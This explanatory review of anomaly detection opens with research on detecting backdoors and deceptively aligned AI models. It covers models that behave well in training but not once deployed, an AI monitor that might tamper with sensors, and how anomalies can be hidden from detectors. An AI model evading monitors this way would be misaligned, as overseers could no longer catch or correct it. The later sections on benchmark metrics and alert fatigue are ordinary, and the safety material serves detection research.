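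A test on EleutherAI's addition problems avoids the first weakness. Alice judges sums correctly, while Bob adds one to the first digit, so he takes 12 + 14 to be 36. Both can answer only "true" or "false". A version of functional attribution that compares all the test cases with one another separated the two perfectly. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and some activation-based detectors had also reached 1.000 on addition in the harder test by Johnston and colleagues. Functional attribution still needs to be tested on tasks where those detectors failed, such as sentiment.

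The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted set, unlike the autoencoder method of Goodge and colleagues. In one image test, its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.988 when 1% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, and to 0.878 at 5%. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect. A trusted set of 50 images was enough for an AUROC of 0.988.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. On one high-end graphics processor, the method took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors. It took 26 seconds per case for Llama 3.1 8B. At 12 seconds each, checking a million cases a day would require about 139 processors running continuously. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method only to check cases that a faster detector has flagged.

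### Planted and natural anomalies

Researchers use backdoors because they know exactly which cases are anomalous and cannot reliably obtain models that develop anomalous reasoning on their own. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors with deceptive alignment, which worries safety researchers because the model behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. In both cases, the model behaves normally on nearly all inputs and differently on a few, but deceptive alignment would arise from ordinary training rather than from an attacker.

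A defence can look better when tested on inserted backdoors than it would against natural anomalies. ARC studied a game in which an attacker inserts a backdoor with a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can train several new models to imitate the suspect one on ordinary inputs, then flag any input on which most of them disagree with it. This works if the backdoor changes the model's answers on few enough inputs, because the new models' training data is then unlikely to contain the trigger. ARC doubts that the strategy would carry over to natural anomalies, because their triggers would depend on the model's own reasoning and training new models might reproduce the problem.

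The argument by Keenan and colleagues has a similar difficulty. A planted trigger often works through weights that matter little for normal cases, but a natural anomaly might reuse the mechanisms behind normal behaviour, so its losses could rise and fall with those of the trusted cases. Anomalies can also be concealed deliberately, by training the model so that anomalous activations look normal. ARC has proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can detect every backdoor at run time.

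*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* warns that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor proxy for realistic cases. One alternative is to use differences that already exist in ordinary models. ARC's example is a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may write the wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because the story implies that the character lacks it. A detector calibrated on the first kind of error would have to flag the second. Researchers don't have to plant an anomaly for this test, but they still need a way to establish which mechanism produced the wrong answer.

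### False alarms from new circumstances

The approach could raise false alarms even in theory, because harmless new circumstances can also change the reason for an output. The diamond may appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because someone tries and a clever defence stops them, or because someone has tampered with the sensors. ARC acknowledged that if the trusted set contains no robberies, the monitor may flag the clever defence as readily as the tampering.

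David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, expects such false alarms to be common. In his example, a robber grabs the diamond with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this event and still exclude tampering. He suspects that even a slightly different drill could set off the alarm, while others at ARC expect that only something more outlandish would. Nobody can test who is right, because the algorithm doesn't exist.

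Defining the normal reason more broadly would reduce the false alarms but let some real anomalies go undetected. Suppose a model behaves well in training only because doing so helps it gain power later. Matolcsi points out that when it later misbehaves, it is arguably still acting for its usual reason.

ARC's first answer was to compare two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Normally, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. That is still the reason after a clever defence, but after tampering, both readings are good because the robber has altered them. The monitor would therefore trace the two readings back to their common cause and flag the case if that cause is something other than the diamond's safety. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

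Matolcsi describes a later proposal that relies on sensor tampering being fragile. Suppose the monitor could delete some of the AI's planned actions and predict what the cameras would then show. If the AI was guarding the diamond, deleting half its actions might let the robber succeed, but all the cameras would show the same empty vault. If the AI was tampering with the cameras, its remaining actions might alter one camera but not another, so one would show a diamond and the other an empty vault. Contradictory pictures would be evidence of tampering, even in unusual circumstances.

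Matolcsi calls the idea clever but doubts that anyone knows how to carry it out or how it connects with ARC's work on explanations. The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially, with over a million subsets for just 20 actions, though he thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this. He also worries that the AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras. Deleting part of that plan might either stop the tampering altogether or leave it complete, with no intermediate case that produces a contradiction.

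The last doubt is that the monitor may flag an honest AI. If the robber is also trying to tamper with the cameras, an honest AI has to defend them. Deleting half of its actions may leave one camera protected and another showing a false picture, which would trigger a false alarm. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

### Mechanisms that may be indistinguishable

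Even with a perfect definition of an explanation, checking which mechanism produced an output might take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within one or two tries, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

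The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime also passes, but for a different reason. Its only prime factor is itself, so the corresponding condition holds automatically.

In the analogy, primes correspond to cases where the diamond is really safe, and Carmichael numbers correspond to cases of tampering. If an AI searches for a number that passes the Fermat test and has some property that is rare among primes, it may well find a Carmichael number. Repeating the test with other values of a would not expose the mistake.

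Better tests can tell the two apart, so this example does not prove that mechanisms can be indistinguishable, and ARC knew of no example that did. But mathematicians used the Fermat test long before they found the better tests, and ARC had no automatic way to derive those from it. A monitor could similarly have a model that predicts diamonds well and no known method of telling why. In a later overview of ARC's research, one of its staff reports that nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and that the work is "mostly on the back burner".

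The earlier post gave perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. In case no such version holds, ARC suggests other defences, such as making the sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier.

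## Do benchmarks show that detectors beat random guessing?

Researchers usually compare detectors on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with labelled anomalies. Benchmarks for time series, such as server traffic or a spacecraft's sensor readings, label every time point as normal or anomalous. The detector gives each point a score, a threshold turns the scores into flags, and a metric compares the flags with the labels. The most common metric has been the F1 score,

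F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Anomalies in time series often span many readings. If a pump fault lasts 500 readings, one alarm may be enough reason to send an engineer, but a detector that flags only one reading has a recall of 0.2%. Researchers therefore introduced point adjustment in 2018, which counts an entire anomalous stretch as flagged if the detector flags at least one point in it. False alarms outside these stretches still count as single points.

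### How one lucky hit becomes 500

Suppose a series has 100,000 points, 10% of which belong to 20 anomalous stretches of 500 points each. A detector flags 1% of all points at random. Before adjustment, about 100 of its 1,000 flags are on anomalous points, so precision is 10%, recall is 1% and F1 is 0.02.

The chance that the random detector misses an entire 500-point stretch is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so it has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one point in each stretch. After adjustment, about 9,930 of the 10,000 anomalous points count as flagged, along with the same 900 false alarms. Precision rises to 92% and F1 to 0.95.

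The inflation depends on long anomalies because, as with repeated looks, each additional point gives a random flag another chance to land in the anomaly. If the anomalous stretches had only five points, random flags could not reach an adjusted F1 above 0.39, whatever share of points the detector flagged.

Counting a fault as found after one alarm is reasonable, but crediting that alarm as 500 correct flags while each false alarm counts once is a mistake. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes an alternative that counts each anomalous stretch as one event. In the example, 20 detected events against 900 false alarms would give a precision of about 2%. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) points out that computing precision before the adjustment would also avoid the problem. It also describes a variant that counts a stretch as found only if an alarm comes within the stretch's first k points. With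 k set to 10, the random detector would find under 10% of the stretches.

### Random scores against published detectors

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) compares random scores with seven published neural detectors on five popular benchmarks. SWaT and WADI come from small-scale water systems, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from servers. The paper also tests a detector that involves no learning and uses the size of the input readings as the anomaly score. The table shows the best of the seven published detectors in each column.

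| Benchmark | Adjusted F1, best published | Adjusted F1, random | Plain F1, best published | Plain F1, random | Plain F1, input size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.810 | 0.216 | 0.781 |
| WADI | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.570 | 0.109 | 0.353 |
| MSL | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.217 | 0.190 | 0.239 |
| SMAP | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.229 |
| SMD | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.529 | 0.080 | 0.494 |

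With point adjustment, random scores beat every published detector on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was SMD, where anomalies are rarer and last only 90 points on average.

Without the adjustment, the published detectors beat random scores, but only barely on MSL. Each method used the threshold that gave its best result on the test data. For random scores, the best threshold usually flags every point, which gives a recall of 1, a precision equal to the base rate b and an F1 of 2b/(1 + b). MSL's base rate is 10.5%, so flagging every point gives an F1 of 0.19. The seven published detectors scored between 0.190 and 0.217.

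Using the size of the input as the anomaly score was a much harder baseline to beat than random guessing. Only one of the seven detectors beat it on more than two benchmarks, and none beat it on MSL. An untrained neural network did about as well as this baseline. Its output is close to zero for any input, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input, which is large whenever a sensor reading jumps.

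Kim and colleagues proposed a metric called PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of its points. To avoid choosing K, they also averaged the F1 score over all values of K. On SWaT, this average was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores.

### Easy, crowded and mislabelled data

A better metric is of little use if the labels are wrong or the anomalies are too easy to find. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found both problems in the most popular benchmarks. They solved 316 of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark (86.1%) with a single line of code, such as one that flags unusually large jumps between neighbouring points. This suggests that success on these series is weak evidence for a complicated detector. It doesn't show that one simple detector would work everywhere, because they chose the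 numbers in that line separately for each series, knowing where the anomalies were.

Anomalies also take up far too much of some test series. In three of the NASA series, a single anomalous stretch fills more than half of the test data. In part of Yahoo's benchmark, the last anomaly tends to come near the end of the series, perhaps because recording stopped when a system failed. A detector that always flags the last point would have a good chance of being right.

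The labels for New York taxi demand show how hard it is to decide what should count as an anomaly. They mark five between July 2014 and January 2015: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that stand out as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and protests after a grand jury decision. A detector that found only those seven would score zero. The anomaly attributed to the marathon was actually caused by the clocks changing that day. All of these are real changes in demand, but a taxi company might want an alarm about a protest and not about a holiday already in its calendar.

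Wu and Keogh built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with 250 series that each contain exactly one labelled anomaly. The detector only has to locate the anomaly, and its score is the share of series in which it does so correctly. Random guessing scores very low because the anomaly typically covers about 0.3% of the series. However, the test does not measure false alarms, because the detector never has to determine whether a series contains an anomaly. Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, add that the archive labels only the most prominent anomaly and leaves other suspicious stretches unlabelled. They also disagree with discarding easy series, because sophisticated detectors sometimes fail on them.

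### Choosing the best of several random runs

Researchers have proposed many replacements for point adjustment. Affiliation-F1 rewards flags for being close in time to an anomaly. Volume under the surface (VUS) allows a margin around each labelled stretch and averages the score over different margin widths. VUS-ROC averages the AUROC this way, and VUS-PR averages the area under the precision–recall curve.

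*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested eleven replacement metrics on six benchmarks, using scores that contained no information about the anomalies. These included independent random numbers, random walks (each score is the previous one plus a random step) and spikes at random places. A random attempt succeeded on a series if its metric value was at least 90% of the best value among six real detectors. The table shows the share of series in the UCR archive on which random attempts succeeded.

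| Metric | Median score of one attempt | Success, one attempt | Success, best of 10 | Success, best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 0.68 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 0.60 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 0.02 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 0.009 | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 0.05 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

A single random attempt rarely succeeded under any metric on this benchmark or the others. Reporting only the best of several attempts made affiliation-F1 and the AUROC-based metrics unreliable, while VUS-PR and PA%K mostly remained reliable. With 41 attempts, random scores succeeded under VUS-ROC but not VUS-PR on 131 series, and the reverse never happened.

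A random walk can get a high AUROC by chance because its scores change slowly. All the points in a short anomalous stretch get similar scores, and the stretch is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. One time in ten it falls in the top 10%, which gives an AUROC of at least about 0.9. Each series had ten random walks among its 41 attempts, and the chance that at least one of the ten scores this well is 65%, close to the 60% that Lyu found.

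High precision is much harder to get by luck. Suppose anomalies make up 0.34% of the points, which is typical of the UCR archive, and the stretch lands at the edge of the top 10%. A threshold low enough to catch it also flags about 30 normal points for every anomalous one, so precision is only about 3%. To reach a precision of 50%, the stretch would have to land in roughly the top 0.3%. Affiliation-F1 fails for a different reason, because it penalizes errors very lightly. A detector that was wrong by four times the length of the anomaly still got a nearly perfect score.

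The precision-based metrics did not always separate real detectors from random guessing. On the NAB benchmark, which includes the taxi data, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded on 25% of series under VUS-PR and on 25–29% under PA%K. On SMD, by contrast, random attempts almost never succeeded under VUS-ROC, because the real detectors scored so well. Lyu also sets aside one precision-based metric, a relative of VUS-PR, under which random attempts often succeeded only because the real detectors scored badly too.

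The experiment probably exaggerates how much ordinary researchers gain from rerunning a detector. Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series, whereas a researcher would normally pick one run for the whole benchmark. Most of the luck cancels out over 250 series, so the best of 41 random runs would still have an average AUROC not far above 0.5. Rerunning inflates scores more when a benchmark has few series or when researchers tune the detector separately for each series.

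### A useless queue with an AUROC of 0.99

Even an accurately reported AUROC from a single run can be misleading when anomalies are rare. Suppose a monitor scores a million normal cases and 10 anomalies, and ranks all 10 anomalies above 99% of the normal cases but below the remaining 1%. Its AUROC is 0.99, but a team working down from the top of the list would have to check 10,000 normal cases before reaching the first anomaly. If the team can check only 1,000 cases, it will find no anomalies.

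The problem is visible in the area under the precision–recall curve, which is about 0.0005 in this example. Liu and Paparrizos recommend VUS-PR for similar reasons, and because small errors in the labelled start and end of an anomaly affect it less than they affect other metrics.

Precision-based metrics, however, depend on the share of cases that are anomalous, which is high in many benchmarks. About 5% of points are anomalous in the test data of TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos assembled from 40 datasets. The project page for their paper, *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), lists dataset averages from 0.2% in a set of credit-card transactions to 18.6% in a set of heart recordings. A detector that catches 80% of anomalies and falsely flags 1% of normal cases has a precision of 79% if 4.5% of cases are anomalies, but only 0.8% if one case in 10,000 is.

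### Simple and deep detectors on TSB-AD

Liu and Paparrizos compared 40 detectors on the TSB-AD benchmark in 2024 and found that simple ones did surprisingly well. Sub-PCA, a decades-old statistical technique, performed best on univariate series, which record one quantity. It learns the main patterns in short windows of data and flags windows that don't fit them. Neural networks did better on multivariate series, which record several quantities at once, but simple networks usually beat complex ones.

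The ranking has changed since then. The table gives selected detectors' VUS-PR scores from *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, 2026) and *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, 2026).

| Series | Detector | Type | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | LEAP | Neural network | 0.62 |
| Univariate | Time-RCD + MAFT | Network pretrained on other time series | 0.59 |
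| Univariate | Ten simple statistics | Statistical | 0.53 |
| Univariate | StreamVAE | Neural network | 0.45 |
| Univariate | Sub-PCA | Statistical | 0.42 |
| Univariate | Isolation forest | Random splits | 0.30 |
| Multivariate | LEAP | Neural network | 0.52 |
| Multivariate | VACE | Neural network | 0.48 |
| Multivariate | PCA | Statistical | 0.31 |
| Multivariate | Convolutional network | Plain neural network | 0.31 |
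| Multivariate | Isolation forest | Random splits | 0.20 |
| Multivariate | Anomaly Transformer | Elaborate neural network | 0.12 |
| Multivariate | DCdetector | Elaborate neural network | 0.09 |

With about 5% of points anomalous, random scores would probably get a VUS-PR between 0.05 and 0.1. Most detectors therefore clearly beat guessing, but DCdetector may not. It is one of the two most cited detectors based on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The best new networks no longer try to reconstruct their input, an approach that risks reconstructing the anomalies too. VACE learns a compact description of short windows and measures how far a new window is from normal ones. LEAP does this too, and also hides parts of the series and predicts them from the rest.

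Simple methods still perform well. The entry by Attia El Hili and colleagues computes statistics for each window, such as the standard deviation, and measures how far each value is from that statistic's median. Choosing two to five statistics for each type of data, using separate labelled series, raised VUS-PR from 0.44 to 0.53. Adding ten candidate statistics, written by a language model from plots of normal and anomalous windows, raised it to 0.59. The largest gain was on human movement data, where anomalies often shift the average level, which none of the original ten statistics measured. As with density models, information about what the anomalies look like helped more than a more sophisticated procedure.

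Results on other benchmarks are mixed. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports a VUS-PR of 0.36 on the TAB benchmark for k-means, a standard clustering method, compared with 0.32 for the pretrained Time-RCD. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) finds that the variance in a moving window beats sophisticated deep detectors, though pretrained networks adapted to the task do even better. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) reports that deep networks can do better on the UCR archive than earlier results suggested.

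All the TSB-AD figures may overstate how well detectors work in real use. To add univariate series, Liu and Paparrizos split some multivariate datasets into single channels and kept the 40% of channels on which the best detector scored highest. This removes channels that carry no sign of the anomaly, but it also removes anomalies that existing detectors can't find. They also warn that pretrained networks may have seen some of the benchmark data during training.

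### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation should report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate that the detector's users intend to accept. Researchers should set the threshold on separate data. Kim and colleagues found that researchers commonly pick the best threshold on the test data, which uses labels that a deployed monitor won't have. Researchers should also report the false-alarm rate that their threshold produces. To be 95% confident that this rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent normal cases with no false alarms.

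Random scores should go through exactly the same evaluation as the detector, including any adjustment and choice of threshold. The result can then serve as the zero point of the scale. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the correction

(score − expected random score) / (maximum score − expected random score),

because wider margins around the labels raise the VUS of random scores too. A VUS-ROC of 0.80 looks good, but if random scores average 0.60, the corrected figure is only 0.50. Researchers should also say how many runs they made and report the average, as Moya-Mota and colleagues do for three runs of LEAP. Since chance is often easy to beat, the comparison should include simple detectors such as the size of the input, the moving variance and, as *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) recommends, a good linear model.

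If anomalies are more common in the benchmark than they will be in use, researchers should recalculate precision for the expected base rate, or for several possible rates if the expected rate is unknown. This calculation uses the benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates, which apply in use only if the cases are similar to those in the benchmark.

The normal test data should include separately labeled harmless unusual cases, such as public holidays in taxi demand data, so that researchers can report how many of them the detector flags. Wu and Keogh included such cases in a recording of a person walking back and forth over a pressure-sensitive plate. The walker slows down to turn at each end, and a good detector should ignore these turns because they appear in both the training and test data. Wu and Keogh created the anomaly by replacing the right foot's reading for a single step with one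 from the weaker left foot. This recording can be used to test whether a detector ignores a familiar harmless change. Testing how it responds to a new one would require a harmless change that is missing from the training data, such as the walker putting on different shoes.

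## What do false alarms cost the people who review them?

A monitor's users can estimate review time from the number of flags they expect. The monitor in the running example checks a million cases a day and raises about 1,009 flags, of which 9 are real anomalies. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag, one day of monitoring takes 168 hours to review, or 21 eight-hour days. That is almost 19 hours of work for each real anomaly flagged.

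The monitor runs all week and most people work five days, so the job would take about 29 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) describes a baseline security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, as having ten full-time staff. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that an organisation would need over 37,000 analysts on every shift at typical false-alarm rates and the data volumes of 2011.

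Ten minutes per flag is an assumption. SANS Institute's sponsored paper *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) uses the same figure and concludes that 4,500 alerts a day would occupy nearly 94 analysts. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one to five minutes as the typical time available for an alert, but doesn't measure it. At two minutes each, the 1,009 flags would take 34 hours, though hurried reviewers would probably miss more genuine anomalies.

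### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a case is an anomaly, c the cost of a review, L the loss if nobody notices the anomaly, and r the chance that a reviewer recognises it. A review always costs c, and on average it prevents a loss of p × r × L. It is worth doing when the second amount is larger, which means when

p > c / (rL).

If a review costs $20, a missed anomaly costs $10,000, and reviewers catch 80% of the anomalies they see, a case is worth reviewing when its chance of being a genuine anomaly is above 20/8,000, or 0.25%. Even a case with a 99.7% chance of being a false alarm is worth reviewing.

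*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) sets the threshold slightly differently, as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 9.1%. This rule omits the cost of reviewing a true alarm, which makes little difference when anomalies are rare. If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $8,000, the threshold is 0.249% instead of 0.25%.

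The average flag in the running example has a 0.9% chance of being an anomaly, so reviewing the whole list is better than reviewing nothing. But the rule applies to each case separately, and flags near the bottom of the list are much less likely to be anomalies. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a case that only just gets flagged has about a 0.05% chance of being an anomaly, and reviewing it loses money. The threshold should be high enough that the lowest-scoring flagged case has a 0.25% chance. The table compares that threshold with the original one and with a list short enough for one person to review.

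| Reviewers | Cases reviewed a day | Anomalies among them | Losses prevented minus review costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 6.7 | $52,500 |
| 6 | 289 | 8.2 | $60,000 |
| 21 | 1,009 | 9.0 | $51,800 |

The stricter threshold detects 0.8 fewer anomalies a day but saves the work of 15 people. One reviewer with a well-ranked list provides about the same net benefit as 21 reviewers with the original list.

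The cost rule requires a real probability for each case, and most anomaly scores are not probabilities. Even a classifier that outputs probabilities can be badly wrong if anomalies were more common in its training data than they are in use. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of normal and anomalous cases, then used on a stream in which one case in 100,000 is an anomaly. When it reports a 99.6% probability of an anomaly, the true probability is only about 0.25%. Chowdhury and Tanvir correct their classifiers' probabilities before applying the threshold, but they tested the rule only in a simulation with no human reviewers.

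The loss a review prevents can also be much smaller than the loss the anomaly causes. If the bank's customer would have noticed the fraud the same evening, an alarm in the afternoon prevents only a few hours of theft.

### Fixed staff and growing queues

Few teams can hire another analyst every time they lower the alert threshold. If the staff can review only K cases a day, all reviews take equally long, and all misses cause equal losses, they should review the K cases most likely to be genuine anomalies. To do this, they need to put the cases in the right order but don't need exact probabilities. If losses differ, they should rank cases by p × r × L, so that a moderately suspicious $1 million transfer comes before a very suspicious $50 payment.

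A detector for such a team should be judged on the cases the team has time to review. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, recommend measuring ranking quality on only as many top-ranked alerts as analysts handle in a day. The single reviewer in the table does well only because the bell-curve assumption puts most anomalies at the top of the ranking. With the detector that ranked all ten anomalies just below 10,000 normal cases, the same reviewer would find none.

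Teams that review flags in order of arrival face growing delays instead. Twenty reviewers can handle 960 flags a day, 49 fewer than the monitor raises. After 100 days they have a backlog of 4,900 flags, and a new flag waits about five days for review.

Delays can be long even when there are enough staff on average, because flags arrive in bursts. If they arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order, spending the same time on each, the average wait is

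ρ / (2(1 − ρ)) × review time,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the flags take up. With ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 95 minutes at 95%, and over eight hours at 99%. A thief may need less than an hour to empty an account, so a false alarm at the front of the queue can make the review of a real theft behind it worthless. Taking the highest-ranked flags first protects the most suspicious cases, but those at the bottom may then wait forever.

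### What "99% false positives" meant

The best-known figure for false alarms in security, 99%, comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The figure is one lead analyst's estimate for their own SOC, and they added, "but we still have to look at them". One survey participant said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

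Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches behaviour that turns out to be legitimate, rather than the result of faulty tools. One manager said that many companies run outdated, vulnerable versions of Java, so a tool that correctly reports them produces a great many alarms. Another customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because it might catch a real attack.

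A better statistical test would not remove such alarms, because recognising them as harmless requires knowledge of the business. Sometimes nobody passes that knowledge on. One team investigated a lot of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool their colleagues had installed without telling them. Incentives also increase the number of false alarms. Analysts who work for outside customers told the researchers that they report doubtful cases to be on the safe side, which leaves the customers to check them.

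In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a nine-person security operations centre at a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% were failed attacks, and only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes per alert, even the lowest daily number would take one person 500 working days to review, so the team could never have examined every alert.

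The 0.01% is a share of alerts, and one attack can produce many alerts. A single compromised database server set off about 1,100, mostly because the intruder used it to try passwords on other machines, so analysts had many chances to notice that attack. But network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, and a company behind a strict firewall might see a different mix of alerts.

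Reviewers' accuracy is harder to measure than their workload. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six real cases from their own SOC and half an hour to judge them. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Two of the six cases were real threats, and the analysts recognised them in 19 of 24 decisions (79%), close to the 80% assumed in the cost calculation. With only 24 decisions, the true rate could easily be 60% or 90%.

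Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with a correct explanation. For a case of harmless developer traffic, 11 analysts gave the right verdict but only one gave the right reason. Several said information was missing when it was in the logs or the asset database. A correct verdict with a wrong explanation still closes the case, but it does not help anyone adjust the rule that raised the alarm, and the next alarm from that rule will take just as long to review.

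### Surveys of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, called alarm fatigue in hospitals, usually means that people who receive too many alarms stop responding to them properly. Ndichu and colleagues define a team as having alert fatigue when at least one of three measurable quantities exceeds what the organisation can tolerate: the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift.

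Surveys mostly measure the burden of false alarms. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who said they encountered false positives "very frequently", defined as more than 80%, rose from 13% to 20%. A security vendor sponsored the survey, and different people may have answered in the two years, so the rise is only weak evidence that monitors are getting worse.

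Another vendor, Illumio, commissioned the survey reported in Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025). The survey found that 67% of teams receive an average of over 2,000 alerts a day, and that teams spend an average of 14.1 hours a week on false positives. A team that receives 2,000 alerts a day and spends 14.1 hours a week on them in total has less than four seconds for each. Either people never open most of the alerts, or the respondents counted only the ones that needed work.

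More staff would help, but they are hard to find and keep. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) had 444 respondents. Their most common answer to a question about the biggest challenge was a lack of skilled staff, although only 14% chose it. Asked how best to retain employees, 26% said meaningful work and 14% said money. If that is right, an employer may lose experienced analysts as well as hours when the job consists mainly of closing false alarms.

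None of these surveys measures whether tired analysts miss more attacks. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI methods for screening alerts and found that only a few tested the methods in working security operations centers.

### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have studied false alarms for longer than machine learning teams have, and they can check an alarm against the patient's condition. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care. The monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

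Reviews give similar or higher figures. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, 85–99% of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and responding to alarms takes up 35% of a nurse's working time. The range is wide partly because it combines two definitions, "false" and "clinically insignificant". An alarm for a real but harmless dip in oxygen is accurate, like the alarm about outdated Java, but needs no action.

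*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* describes nurses ignoring alarms or inappropriately switching them off. It also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission made safer alarm systems a national goal for 2014.

It is less clear how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that good evidence is lacking and that researchers disagree about how to measure fatigue. In a survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is a weak test because a small survey can easily miss a moderate effect and days worked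 are only a rough measure of exposure to alarms.

### The Epic sepsis model

The most prominent case of a predictive model burdening clinicians with alerts is a sepsis model by Epic, a US supplier of hospital record software. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUROC of 0.63 and raised an alert in 18% of stays. It detected 33% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these results as a reason for testing the model elsewhere.

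Even the 12% overstated the model's usefulness, because clinicians had already recognised many of the patients it flagged. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 of the 6,971 stays with an alert. In the cost rule, only those patients add much to the loss that a review can prevent.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The new version clearly ranks patients better, but its precision was still low and its alert burden high, partly because sepsis is uncommon. Precision and alert burden also varied between institutions.

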